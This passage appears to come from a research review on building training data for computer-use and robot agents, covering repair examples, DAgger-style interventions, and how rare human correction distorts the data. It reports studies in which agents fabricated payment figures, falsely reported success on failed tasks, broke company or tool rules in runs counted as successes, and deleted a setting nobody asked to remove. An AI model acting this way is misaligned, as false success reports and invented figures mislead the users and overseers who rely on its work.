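*r<sub>i</sub>* is the share of proposed actions that the critic accepts in state *i*. *V<sub>i</sub>* is the number of times the system has already branched from that state, *V*<sub>*p*(*i*)</sub> is the same count for the state before it, and *c* sets how strongly the system favours states it has rarely tried. Suppose the critic accepts three of four proposals at the File menu but only one of four at the save dialog. The first term is 0.25 for the File menu and 0.75 for the save dialog, so the system restarts from the save dialog and lets the agent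 continue, unless it has already branched from there often. Some of these new runs fail in ways that the first four attempts didn't.

When a run fails, another model compares it with neighbouring branches, locates the error and writes advice. The system replays the run up to the faulty state, and an agent with access to the advice tries to finish the task from there. In one example, the agent had already completed a task about language settings but carried on and removed English from the list. Two steps later, the advice was to restore English because the user hadn't asked to remove it, and the agent did so in the new branch.

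The training examples don't include the advice as an input, so the model must learn to infer the repair from the screen and the history. Bu and colleagues also mask at the level of single steps. Critics select correct steps from both successful and failed runs, and everything before a selected step serves only as context. In one example, an earlier step typed "5.5" into a colour setting without clearing the old value, which left "55155.9" in the field. The model learns to recognise the wrong value and select the whole field before typing again.

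This pipeline is also poorly suited to keeping checks that find nothing wrong. The critic is instructed to reject redundant actions. A step enters the "reflective" part of the data only if its reasoning identifies an earlier action as wrong and plans a correction, so a step that confirms a successful save doesn't qualify.

### Whose mistakes help most?

Bu and colleagues compared human and agent-derived data by training the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 100,000 steps each time. Reflections make up 10,000 of the steps in each of the three mixtures that contain them. All-Pass@4 is the share of tasks that the agent completes in all four independent attempts.

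| Training data | OSWorld success | All-Pass@4 | Success after an inherited mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps without reflections | 15.3% | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| Human steps and human reflections | 16.1% | 8.4% | 11.5% |
| Human steps and reflections on agents' errors | 18.8% | 11.6% | 19.5% |
| Agent-derived steps and reflections | 21.4% | 14.1% | 22.1% |

Reflections on human errors helped only slightly. Replacing them with reflections on agents' errors changed a tenth of the data but raised OSWorld success by 2.7 points and success after an inherited mistake by eight points. Replacing the other 90% of the data raised OSWorld success by about another 2.7 points, but success after an inherited mistake by only 2.6. The ability to recover seems to come mainly from the reflections on agents' errors.

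The type of error may not be the only reason. The human and agent-derived reflections came from different processes for writing the reasoning, and some of the agent-derived steps came from Qwen3-VL-Plus, a much stronger model than the one being trained. The mistakes came from Qwen3-VL-Plus, OpenCUA-7B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, so they weren't strictly the trained model's own. The last column somewhat favours RoTS, because the same team designed that test around the kinds of error it set out to generate.

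In a second comparison, the team kept the mixture at 90% ordinary and 10% reflective steps and the budget similar, but varied how it produced the runs. Sampling whole runs gave 18.1% on OSWorld and 8.6% on All-Pass@4. Adding branches from failed runs raised these to 19.5% and 12.1%. Examples of repair thus improved the agent's ability to succeed repeatedly more than its average score. This would make sense if they mostly help the agent recover on tasks where some attempts start well and then go wrong.

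With 800,000 training steps, the 32-billion-parameter version completed 47.4% of tasks on average and 33.8% in all four attempts. OpenCUA-32B, the larger model Wang and colleagues trained on human recordings, completed 34.1% and 15.5%. The gap between average and repeated success was therefore 13.6 percentage points for the model trained on repairs and 18.6 for OpenCUA-32B. Both models perform well below today's best agents.

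### Too many reflections

More repairs didn't always help. Bu and colleagues varied the share of reflective steps from zero to 30% while holding the total at 100,000. Success was highest, at 21.4%, when the share was 10%. It fell to 14.8% at a 30% share, which was worse than with no reflective steps.

The larger share left fewer ordinary steps, but 70,000 remained, so a shortage of them probably doesn't explain most of the drop. Bu and colleagues attribute the drop to ineffective reflection, and found that even their final model sometimes wasted steps reconsidering its work.

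For example, suppose a suspicious-looking screen appears after 90% of mistakes but also in 10% of situations where nothing is wrong. If 10% of the training steps are repairs, half of the suspicious screens in the data are followed by a repair. If 30% are repairs, that share rises to about 79%. If 10% of steps in actual use follow a mistake, a model trained with 30% repairs will start a repair on about 79% of suspicious screens, although only half need one. In the spreadsheet task, it might reopen a file that was never closed or undo a correct export.

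These numbers are invented, and a model that could tell perfectly whether something had gone wrong wouldn't have this problem. The calculation suggests that the right share depends on how often an agent makes mistakes and how visible those mistakes are. The 10% optimum comes from one small model and one dataset, so it is a poor guide for other agents. Developers can easily test different shares on their own data.

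### Handing over partway

*Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) produces repairs without locating the mistake. An agent works alone for 1 to 20 actions, a range chosen because most failures begin early. The same model then continues with the help of a written note about the task, and if it succeeds, the continuation becomes training data.

Gemini 3 Pro writes the note from the agent's earlier successes and failures. The note contains a plan, the important parts of the interface, known traps, and signs that the task is complete. These signs are meant to keep agents from declaring success too early, so the runs may include more checking than usual. A judge then reviews the runs that pass the success verifier and removes any that succeeded by accident or contain redundant loops or unsafe actions.

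The agent's first *k* actions stay in the history but don't count towards the loss. If the handover in run C came after two actions, training would mask both the click on "Close" and the correct opening of the File menu. Masking by position takes less work than grading every step, and it avoids the risk of labelling an early error as a good action. It also discards correct early steps, and in some runs the agent has made no mistakes before the handover. The team found that training on the first *k* actions as well as the rest of the run gave worse results.

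The note isn't part of the training input, so the agent has to manage without it in use. After several rounds, the results on OSWorld-Verified were:

| Base model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| STEP3-VL-10B | 24.1% | 53.2% |

The team also had the trained models take over partway through 142 tasks that the original agent had failed. Without any note, the 8-billion-parameter model completed 39.2% of them, up from 18.9% before training, and the larger Qwen model completed 50.3%, up from 18.8%. The models had therefore learned to continue another agent's unfinished work.

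The method explains only part of the improvement, because the training data also included successful runs by stronger models. In the first round, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 39.9% without the notes and 45.7% with them, so the notes account for 5.8 of the 13 points gained. Varying the moment of handover also helped, since four narrower ranges of *k* gave only 41.0% to 43.2%.

### Repairing a failed attempt at the command line

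Agents that work through typed commands face a similar problem. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B until its attempt ended in failure, then saved the state of the machine. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continued from that state. It was told that the attempt had failed but not which tests it had failed, so it had to inspect the files to find the problem.

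The team kept about 10,000 successful repairs, after removing those that broke the task's rules or repeated a failed command without real changes. In training, the failed attempt serves as history, and only the stronger model's text counts towards the loss.

A fixed collection of failures becomes outdated as the agent improves, so the team added reinforcement learning on new ones, which are held in a queue that drops the oldest. After the agent fails a task, the system can restore the failed state and have the agent make 16 separate attempts to repair it. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat repairs that pass and less likely to repeat those that fail. The agent gets no credit for the steps that caused the original failure.

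The success rates on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, were:

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the base model) | 20.2% |
| Imitation of repairs | 25.8% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning that includes repairs | 34.8% |

The last two rows differ by about six tasks, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain. Recovery rates also rose for all five kinds of error examined, but they stayed at or below 32% for every kind except mistakes in using commands.

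ReTerm's training examples include an explicit message that the agent's previous attempt failed. A user's computer usually gives no such message, and *Lost in Recovery* showed that some agents can repair a mistake when told to but rarely do so unprompted. The team also found better recovery within ordinary first attempts, where the agent had no warning, so some of the skill seems to carry over.

### The case for removing failures

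*CLEANER*, a paper from January 2026, takes the opposite approach and removes failures from the recorded runs. Its agents solve problems in mathematics, science and programming by writing and running code. When an agent corrects code that failed, the method replaces the failed code with the working version, so the agent learns from the run as if it had got the code right the first time. The paper reports gains in reinforcement learning.

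There is good reason to do this, because reinforcement learning that rewards only the final result makes every action in a successful run more likely, including the failed ones. An agent can then learn to write careless code and fix it afterwards. WebSTAR's results suggest the same danger in imitation, since training on the bad steps of successful runs lowered performance by almost ten points. Both approaches stop the agent from learning the bad action, but they differ in whether the agent still sees it in the history and learns the repair that followed.

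Differences between the tasks could explain much of this disagreement. Failed code often returns an error immediately and changes nothing, so replacing it with the corrected code produces a run that could really have happened. But a mistaken click on "Close" or a command that saves to the wrong folder changes the computer's state, and the problem may surface only several steps later. Removing such a mistake properly means restoring an earlier state and continuing from there, as Yu and colleagues do in *CUA-Master*.

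The agent's existing abilities probably matter too. CLEANER relies on corrections that the agent has already made by itself, so removing them from the record only takes away examples of something it can already do. The base model that Bu and colleagues trained completed at most 5.1% of tasks at any depth of their recovery test before training, so it had much more to gain from seeing repairs.

The training method alone doesn't explain why the results conflict, because ReTerm also uses reinforcement learning and its agent improved when the team kept failures in the history. But the strong results of CUA-Master-27B show that a clean record doesn't prevent an agent from becoming capable, at least if it later practises on its own attempts.

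On this reading, rewriting suits immediate, harmless errors that the agent can already fix, while masking suits errors whose effects must be repaired. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no experiment here compares the same model trained on rewritten and masked versions of the same runs.

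## How are runs recorded when a person steps in only after a failure?

Masking and rewriting both need a run that eventually includes the right action. If the agent can't find it, a person or a stronger model has to take over or correct the agent, which researchers call an intervention. The approach that needs the least help is to let the agent work alone until it fails, then intervene. Projects that work this way can produce very different training data, depending on whether anyone carries out the correction and what happens to the steps after the mistake.

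### From labelling every step to taking over

Most of these methods descend from DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the algorithm of Ross and colleagues. It works in rounds:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the developer trains a first agent on the demonstrations.
2. The agent attempts the task. For every state it reaches, the expert gives the action they would have chosen.
3. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new agent on the whole collection.
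4. The developer repeats steps 2 and 3 for several rounds and keeps the agent that does best in validation.

Each round records pairs (*s*, *π*\*(*s*)), where *s* is a state the agent reached and *π*\*(*s*) is the action the expert would choose there. The agent's actions determine which states enter the data, but the agent never trains on those actions. The expert can also control part of each run, because a weak early agent reaches states that a better one would never visit. Ross and colleagues found that giving the agent full control from the second round onwards often worked best.

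This takes a lot of expert time. The expert must give 80 answers for an 80-step run, including answers for steps the agent already got right. The theoretical guarantee also requires more rounds for longer tasks.

People also give worse answers when their choices have no effect, according to Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*. A driver relies on feeling the car respond, and DAgger either ignores the driver's steering or switches control back and forth at random. In their human-gated version, the person decides when to take control:

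1. The developer trains a first agent on demonstrations, as in DAgger.
2. The agent acts while a person watches.
3. When the person judges the situation unsafe, they take over, steer back to safety and then return control.
4. The system records the person's actions only while they have control.
5. The developer adds these actions to the earlier data, retrains the agent and starts the next round.

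Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car weaving between simulated obstacles. The agent trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger agent had one collision and left the road once, and the behaviour-cloning agent had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the tests were too short to establish the size of the difference.

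HG-DAgger removes most of the labelling, but someone still has to watch. Kelly and colleagues warn that it doesn't suit tasks in which a person can't recognize danger and react quickly. In a moving car, that person must act before the crash. A developer of computer-use agents can often wait for the failure, because resetting a virtual machine undoes the damage. The developer can even make the corrections after the run ends.

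### Correcting the first mistake afterwards

In *SecAgent*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for Chinese phone apps. People carried out some of the tasks, and the team trained a small agent on the recordings. That agent then attempted the remaining tasks alone, several times each, with a limit of 30 steps. Annotators checked each run from the beginning and approved the correct actions. At the first wrong action, they entered the right one and stopped. If the agent rarely completed a task, a person did it instead. After each batch, the team retrained the agent on all the annotated data.

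The collection has 29,711 runs with a total of 192,666 steps, of which 121,265 are annotated. The team discarded everything after the first error and trained only on annotated steps, which excluded the other 71,401 steps (37%).

An annotator sees the run only after it has ended, so nobody carries out the correction. The corrected screen also comes from before the mistake had any effect, so the agent learns what it should have done there but gets no example of how to continue after a wrong action. Under DAgger, an expert would have labeled the off-path states in the discarded steps with the correct actions.

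Stopping at the first error also reduces the number of late steps in the data. If an agent makes a mistake on 10% of its steps, annotators reach the tenth step in only 39% of runs that are long enough to have one, and the twentieth in 14%. The loss is small in this dataset, where runs average six or seven steps, but would be serious for long desktop workflows. Tasks that people carry out themselves make up for some of the loss.

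The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on a phone agent trained mainly on physical devices, gives a good argument for stopping early. One wrong tap opens the wrong page and causes most of the errors that follow, so correcting only the "first key error" fixes the root cause with the least effort. Xiaomi's annotators replay failed runs, supply the right action and write a short reason for it. Unlike in SecAgent, the wrong step stays in the history, so another model can continue from the resulting state and show how to recover.

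### Letting a stronger model take over

In Xiaomi's system, a stronger teacher model scores each of the agent's actions during a run and explains the score. If several scores in a row fall below a threshold, the teacher takes control. It has a limited number of steps to bring the run back to a workable path, and then the agent continues.

For every step, the system stores the screenshot, the history, the agent's proposed action, the teacher's score and explanation, and the action carried out. It also stores a provenance flag that records who chose that action, and a separate flag for whether a takeover was in progress. A developer can use these flags to count the steps that needed help, such as the two the person took in run D, or to treat those steps differently in training.

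*Learning to Fold* (2026), a robotics project that won a prize in a garment-folding contest, used these labels to weight its training data. It labelled each video frame by whether a human or the robot was in control, and gave human corrections the most weight. In a gradual form of loss masking, the weight of the robot's own actions fell to zero over the five seconds before each takeover, since those actions had probably led to the failure.

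Labelling every step becomes practical again when the expert is a model. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied DAgger to agents that fix software bugs. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher's share of turns shrinks from round to round. The teacher supplies a training answer for every turn, regardless of who acted. An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way solved 29.8% of the bugs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative training method. Another version, with a single late handover from the student to the teacher, was only competitive with the best alternative. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) also uses a single handover partway through the run.

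*GUI-360°* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recorded runs without human involvement. Its agent first attempted tasks in Word, Excel and PowerPoint with GPT-4o. When it failed, the system ran the task again from the start with the stronger GPT-4.1. GPT-4o completed 11.6% of the tasks and GPT-4.1 completed 16.4% of those that remained, for a total of 26.1%. A model judged success and agreed with human annotators on 86 of 100 runs. People still prepared the 66 starting documents and workbooks.

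The training set contains 13,750 successful runs, averaging 7.7 steps. Mu and colleagues separately released 62,170 failed runs, averaging 17.6 steps. Because the stronger model starts over, its successful runs don't show how to continue from the state where the weaker model got stuck. Nearly three quarters of the tasks have no successful run, so the usual skew of rollouts towards easier tasks is strong here.

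### Approving each action as it happens

ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) criticizes correcting runs afterwards because this reveals a model's weaknesses only after the task has failed. In its system, an annotator works through a task in a live virtual machine. At every step, the latest version of the agent proposes actions with its reasoning, and the annotator accepts one or enters a better thought and action. The chosen action runs immediately, so the annotator sees the result before deciding on the next step.

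Annotators make many more decisions this way than if they waited for failures, and they usually prevent the agent's mistakes from taking effect. ByteDance calls the resulting data "strictly on-policy", meaning that it covers the situations the current agent really visits. That is only partly true, because an agent working alone would carry out its mistakes and reach states that a careful annotator prevents. A simple provenance flag also works badly here, because the agent proposes each accepted action and a person approves it.

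To compare these procedures, suppose an agent opens the File menu, clicks "Close" by mistake, and takes eight more actions without getting the spreadsheet back.

| Procedure | What enters the training data | Contains a repair? |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | An expert answer for each of the ten screens | Yes, at least its first step |
| HG-DAgger | The person's actions from takeover until the spreadsheet is open again | Yes |
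| *SecAgent* | Opening the File menu, then "Export As" | No |
| *Xiaomi-GUI-0* takeover | The teacher's repair, with the failed steps as history | Yes |
| *UI-TARS-2* | A run in which the annotator replaces "Close" with "Export As" | No |
| *GUI-360°* | A new run by the stronger model, if it succeeds | Not of this mistake |

When the agent has full control, nobody carries out the expert's answers, so DAgger may collect the first step of the repair eight times without ever collecting the last. The next agent can get further because it has learned that first step.

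The table also shows that human correction doesn't always produce examples of recovery. If an annotator prevents the first error or fixes it afterwards, the resulting data looks much like a clean demonstration.

### The case for stepping in rarely

Waiting for failures saves labour because people don't spend time on steps the agent can already do. It also directs their work to the states where the agent goes wrong. In a robot study, *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), the robot succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes with 26,373 labels from the expert's own runs, and in 87.8% with the same number from states it had reached itself. Even 111,555 labels from the expert's runs gave only 78.8%. However, the teacher labelled the states the robot visited whether or not it had failed, so the result supports labelling the states the agent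 reaches more than waiting for failures.

In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) tested selective correction on a two-armed robot with seven tasks, such as folding a towel and packing a box. For each task, the robot first learned from 30 full demonstrations. One version then received ten more. Two other versions received only the stretches in which an operator took over during the robot's own attempts, collected over two rounds. The operator decided when to switch control in one of these versions, and the system decided in the other.

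| Training data | Average success | Added control time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 30 full demonstrations | 30.9% | none |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 seconds |
| Corrections timed by the operator | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Corrections timed by the system | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

Automatically timed corrections did better than extra full demonstrations on all seven tasks and needed about 74% less added control time. Corrections timed by the operator also did better than extra full demonstrations on average, but did worse on three tasks. Tang and Zhi suggest that operators often kept control for too long and so recorded actions that the robot didn't need to learn.

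The real saving in labour is probably smaller than 74%, because the measure counts the time an operator spends steering but not the time spent standing by while the robot works alone. The corrections also got extra weight in training. In each round, new corrections supplied a third of the training examples although they made up a much smaller share of the recorded time, and some of the improvement may come from that weighting. The team also filtered for success by keeping corrections only from attempts that succeeded, so the data excludes attempts where help came too late.

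Standing by takes less human time if the agent improves quickly or one person can cover several machines. In *Recova* (2026), people took over in seven of eight robot episodes in the first round of DAgger training and in none of seven in the fourth. In a later 14-minute session with four robot stations, human control took up 11% of the stations' combined time, or about six minutes. These samples are small and come from robots. With a desktop agent, taking the controls may take a second, but working out what the agent has done to a spreadsheet over the last 40 steps can take much longer.

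### Deciding when to step in

The simplest rule is for a person to step in when they see something go wrong. HG-DAgger applies this rule during the run, so each machine usually needs its own supervisor. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) instead uses an automatic alarm that goes off when the force the robot measures differs from the force it predicted, so one expert can supervise several robots.

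People also step in for reasons other than mistakes. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that users took over when an agent clicked the wrong element, acted too soon or got stuck in a loop, but also when it went against a preference they hadn't stated. A user who asks for toothpaste may think of a brand only when the agent picks another one. The correction then depends on something the agent couldn't know, and an agent that imitates it may learn to guess a brand instead of asking. A provenance flag records who chose the action but not why, so it helps to record a short reason as well, like the ones Xiaomi's annotators write.

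A system can also try to predict failure. Kelly and colleagues trained several copies of their driving agent and measured uncertainty by how much the copies disagreed. They recorded the uncertainty at each human takeover and set a threshold by averaging the last quarter of these values. In simulation, agents that started in situations above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it.

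AutoIntervene compares the robot's camera images and planned movements with those in successful runs. It hands control to the operator after two poor matches in a row and takes it back after two good ones. The robot's model keeps planning in the background while the operator steers. In testing, the system interrupted all ten attempts with a displaced box and none of the ten ordinary attempts. Two earlier methods, adapted to the same robot, interrupted 80% and 90% of the ordinary attempts. The test was small and covered only one task, and it counted an interruption as timely even if it came up to three seconds after a failed grasp.

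A false alarm wastes an operator's time and adds a demonstration of something the agent could already do, while a missed failure may let the agent delete a file or send an email. The right alarm threshold therefore depends on how easily the developer can undo the agent's actions.

Another rule limits human help in advance. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) as a method in which the robot requests help when a state is unfamiliar or likely to lead to failure, up to a set number of interventions. The limit makes the amount of human effort predictable, but the amount of help in the data then partly reflects the limit. If an agent needs help on 20% of its steps and the limit is 5%, the record will show a person in control for at most 5% of the run.

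*UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control. A person remains only as a backup.

### Returning control, stopping or starting again

After a correction, HG-DAgger, AutoIntervene and Xiaomi's teacher all return control to the agent. The run can then reach later parts of the task, where further weaknesses can appear. One AutoIntervene run contains two takeovers. The drawback is that the agent continues from a state it might never have reached alone.

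In *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), operators step in when the robot looks about to fail. They must first bring it back to a familiar state and then complete the current part of the task. The episode ends as soon as they finish, so that the data for later parts doesn't come from states produced by a mixture of robot and human control. The robot learns the later parts from full demonstrations and from runs in which it reaches them without help.

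Restarting the run, as in GUI-360°, gives the cleanest record but discards the situation that led to the failure. Rewinding only part of the way keeps more of the run. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), the operator can return the robot to any point in the last five seconds and start the correction before the error has grown. The snapshots in *CUA-Master* allow the same kind of rewinding on a computer, but much further back. In both cases, rewinding teaches the agent to avoid the mistake more than to repair it.

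When a person returns control and the run succeeds, the developer must also decide whether to train on the whole run or only on the person's part. HG-DAgger keeps only the person's part. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) compared the two options on a robot that folds boxes and hangs up jackets. After two rounds, average task progress was 79.8% with training on complete corrected runs and 69.8% with training on the interventions alone. The complete runs contain more data, which could explain the difference, but they also include the robot's actions before each takeover. With provenance flags, a developer could find these actions and mask the ones that led to the failure.

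## What does rare intervention do to the recorded behaviour?

Masking the steps that led to a takeover works only if somebody knows which steps those were. A person who waits for visible failure sees the result of a mistake but may never see the mistake. Waiting also affects which risky actions get questioned, what the corrections look like and which tasks stay in the data. Researchers have measured parts of all four effects, but mostly on robots or on agents working without supervision, so applying the results to training data for desktop agents takes some inference.

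| Distortion | Measured | Argued |
|---|---|---|
| The original mistake stays in the record as if approved | Mistakes in software often stay hidden for many steps | Supervisors miss them too, and desktop agents then learn them |
| Risky steps that happened to work go uncorrected | Many successful runs by customer-service agents break the rules | Rare intervention leaves such steps in the training data |
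| Corrections begin in bad states and are often detours | People correcting simulated robots often lose ground | People correcting desktop agents do the same |
| Tasks that need much help drop out | Some projects report how many tasks ended without a success | Agents trained on the rest are weaker on hard tasks |

### The mistake behind the visible failure

*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, describes a run that went wrong at step 2. The agent tried to enter the project's folder, the command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built a website in the wrong folder until an error message revealed the problem at step 23. If a supervisor had stepped in at that point, moved the files and let the agent finish, the run would have passed, and the record would still contain 21 steps in the wrong folder with no sign that anyone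 objected to them.

Such delays are common in long desktop tasks. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by six agents on 184 tasks, about two thirds of which involved several applications. Ten graduate researchers traced each failure to the earliest decisive mistake that the agent never undid. Only 19% of these mistakes were slips in carrying out actions. The others were mostly misreadings of the screen, bad plans and errors about when to stop. These stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% surfaced only at the final step.

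In one run, the agent skipped seven real payment profiles and made up the charges at step 14. The false figures went into a saved memo and, 50 steps later, into a draft post. A supervisor who noticed them in the post and corrected them only there would leave the memo wrong.

An attentive person might notice such mistakes sooner than these figures suggest, because the team defines the delay by when the agent becomes aware of the error and counts only mistakes that the agent never undid. But a supervisor who relies on the agent to report trouble would often miss it. When agents took over runs that had already gone wrong, they mentioned a problem in only 20% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) examined 125 failed tasks from a system that divides computer work among several agents. In 111 of them, the system reported success although the final state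 was wrong. A supervisor waiting for the system to give up or use up its budget would have stepped in at most 14 times.

Training on uncorrected steps can greatly reduce a robot's success rate, though the effect varies by task. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) compared training on demonstrations and corrections alone with training on all the data, including the robot's own steps. On a simulated task of moving strawberries, the robot succeeded in 92.8% of trials when trained on demonstrations and corrections alone. When trained on all the data, it succeeded in 10.8%, down from 53.2% before any corrections. On a task with a fridge and a radio, the two methods were almost equal, at 90.0% and 88.0%.

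The two robots' results may differ because the strawberry robot used a smaller model trained on task data, while the fridge robot started from a large pretrained model. Computer-use agents also start from large pretrained models, so the damage from bad steps may be closer to the fridge result. That damage may still matter, since the web agents in *WebSTAR* also did better without them.

Ai and colleagues also give the 15 video frames before each takeover their own label, so developers can treat them differently. A fixed window works for a robot that fumbles an object just before the operator reacts. On a desktop, a window of five steps would miss a mistake made 17 steps before the takeover, so someone has to search for the mistake.

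A short note on where the mistake happened may therefore be worth storing with each correction. Hu, Li and colleagues found that agents' recovery improved only about a third as much when they were told just that an error existed as when they were also told its location and type. The experiment tested hints during a run, not training, but it suggests that locating the error is a large part of the difficulty for agents.

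### Risky steps that happened to work

A supervisor who waits for failure has no reason to correct a shortcut that usually works. Suppose an agent sends emails without checking the recipients, and this goes well in 95 of 100 runs. In the other five, the supervisor steps in afterwards and sends an apology to the wrong recipient. If the developer trains on the unaided successes and the corrections, the data contains 95 examples of sending without a check and none of checking first, because each correction starts after the email has gone out.

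Whether this happens depends on which recorded steps are used for training. In *RaC*, the robot project that ends each run after an intervention, Hu, Wu and colleagues train on the robot's own steps only from runs that it finished without help. This excludes the robot's steps from runs that needed a rescue but keeps every shortcut that succeeded. Ai and colleagues got their best results by leaving out all of the robot's own steps, which removes successful shortcuts but also many good actions.

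The best measurements of rule-breaking in successful runs come from customer-service agents that use software tools instead of a screen. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on airline and retail tasks. Of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes, 27% to 78% included a violation, such as ignoring a company rule or telling the customer something that the retrieved data didn't support. With those runs disqualified, no model completed more than 24% of tasks properly in all four attempts.

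A model made most of these judgements, and some of the violations it found may be minor. In others, the agent broke a rule and succeeded by luck. *Willful Disobedience* describes an agent that was required to use a calculator tool for all arithmetic but added $248 and $259 in its reply instead. The sum was correct, so the run would pass an outcome check, but the same habit could produce a wrong refund in another run.

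These studies show that a successful run is weak evidence that nobody needed to step in. They don't compare a supervisor who waits for the agent to fail with one who watches closely, and real users don't always wait. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* found that some users stopped the agent to prevent mistakes, particularly when a mistake would be irreversible or they had already had to repeat the task. Data from experienced users might therefore contain more early corrections than data from annotators told to wait for failure.

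### How good are the corrections?

Developers often treat a correction as a demonstration by an expert. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, tested that assumption with eight people who supervised a simulated robot on three object-handling tasks. The 24 training sessions produced about 2,000 runs. The team also trained a reference controller for each task and used it to estimate how many more steps the robot would need after any given action. The cost of an action *a* in state *s* is then

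$$\text{cost}(s,a)=\frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

where *n* is the estimated number of steps to the goal after the action, and *a*\* is the reference controller's choice. A cost of 1 means that the person's action was as good as the controller's. The mean cost was 1.91 for actions in full demonstrations and 3.16 for actions in interventions.

The human action was better than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the human took over.

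People also tended to step in late, after the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. Its action at the moment of takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. Stalled progress is far from a full explanation of when people step in. A model based on it predicted 61% of takeovers, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct, about twice the rate for random guessing.

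The estimates of added steps probably make the participants' actions look worse than they were. One ordinary movement should add only a step or two to a task, unless it drops the object, so an average above 3 is surprisingly high. The reference controller may undervalue actions from a different but valid strategy, such as gripping an object from the other side, and Teegavarapu and colleagues did observe differences in strategy. The participants also steered the arm with a device that gave them only limited control, and a better interface might have produced better corrections.

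In some settings, corrections can be very good training data even if people take longer routes than an ideal controller would. Ai and colleagues gave operators leader arms that moved with the robot and let them take over by touch. Across eight tasks, training on 100 corrected runs gave an average success rate of 93.9%, compared with 58.3% for 100 additional full demonstrations. A script generated the corrective movements in the two simulated tasks, but people made them in the six real ones, where success was at least 92%.

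### Going back or pushing on

A detour can also be what an agent needs to learn. Hu, Wu and colleagues distinguish recovery, which returns the robot to a familiar earlier state, from correction, which moves the current task forward. Backing away from a badly placed object before trying again is a recovery. The measure in *Q-OIL* would count it as negative progress, so some of the stretches with negative progress may have been sensible recoveries.

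On a simulated assembly task, operators who were not told to go back first recorded recovery and correction in a ratio between 1:3 and 1:10, and the share of recovery fell sharply in later rounds. With the instruction, the ratio stayed between 1:1 and 1:2. People who step in rarely may therefore produce data that shows how to continue from a bad state but seldom how to get out of it.

The instruction to retreat seems to help. On a real shirt-hanging task, the *RaC* robot reached 78.3% success with five hours of data, whereas an earlier project needed about 89 hours to reach 75%. The robots and models differed, so the comparison is rough. In the simulated task, successful *RaC* runs were the longest on average because they contained more retries.

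Hu, Wu and colleagues also compared ending the run when the operator lets go with having the robot continue. On the simulated task, ending the run gave better results for the same amount of human data. This evidence comes from only one task, and in *I3L* the robots continued after each correction and still became reliable.

Some of these findings should carry over to software better than others. Web users also step in when an agent gets stuck or starts looping, so late takeovers are likely on a desktop too. The inefficiency of human movements carries over less well, because most people handle a mouse and keyboard far better than a remote-controlled arm. Continuing after a correction may also do less harm in software, because once a person has picked the right folder in a dialog, the screen looks the same as if the agent had picked it, although the history is different.

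How much a person must do to rescue a desktop run depends on the task. *Plover* (2026), which lets users edit an agent's plan and repair single steps, examined OSWorld tasks that an agent had failed. It concludes that many failures were local problems that people could fix from what they saw on the screen, without writing code. But those tasks are mostly short. In the long workflows that Hu, Li and colleagues studied, a supervisor might have to inspect several applications to find the cause of a failure.

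### The tasks that drop out

When help is scarce, tasks that need a lot of it often end without a successful run and drop out of the training set. The Tencent team makes a similar point in *UI-Mate* about runs that agents produce without help, which "remain biased toward tasks that current agents can execute" and toward environments that are easy to set up. The team observed this while building a dataset and gives no figure for the size of the bias. Losses can be large, as in *GUI-360°*, which lost nearly three quarters of its tasks.

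Rare intervention keeps some difficult tasks in the dataset that would be lost with no intervention, but the remaining losses still change the mix of tasks. Suppose 30 of 100 attempts involve several applications, and a developer drops 20 attempts, including 15 of those 30. The share of attempts involving several applications falls from 30% to 19%, and a reader of the finished dataset can't tell that it was ever higher.

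The Tencent team counters the bias by mapping the skills each application requires. It generates more tasks for skills with too few examples, samples by task length so that short tasks don't crowd out long ones, and breaks failed or stalled runs into smaller tasks. Sampling by skill coincided with a gain of 15.5 percentage points on tasks that involve several applications, although the team notes that this was not a controlled test.

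One of the team's rules could work against this aim. If a skill has plenty of tasks but agents rarely succeed at them, the team takes this as a sign that the tasks or environments are defective. Many such tasks probably are broken, but current agents would also rarely succeed at sound tasks that are too hard for them. A person could tell the two apart by attempting a sample of the rejected tasks.

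### How autonomous is the data?

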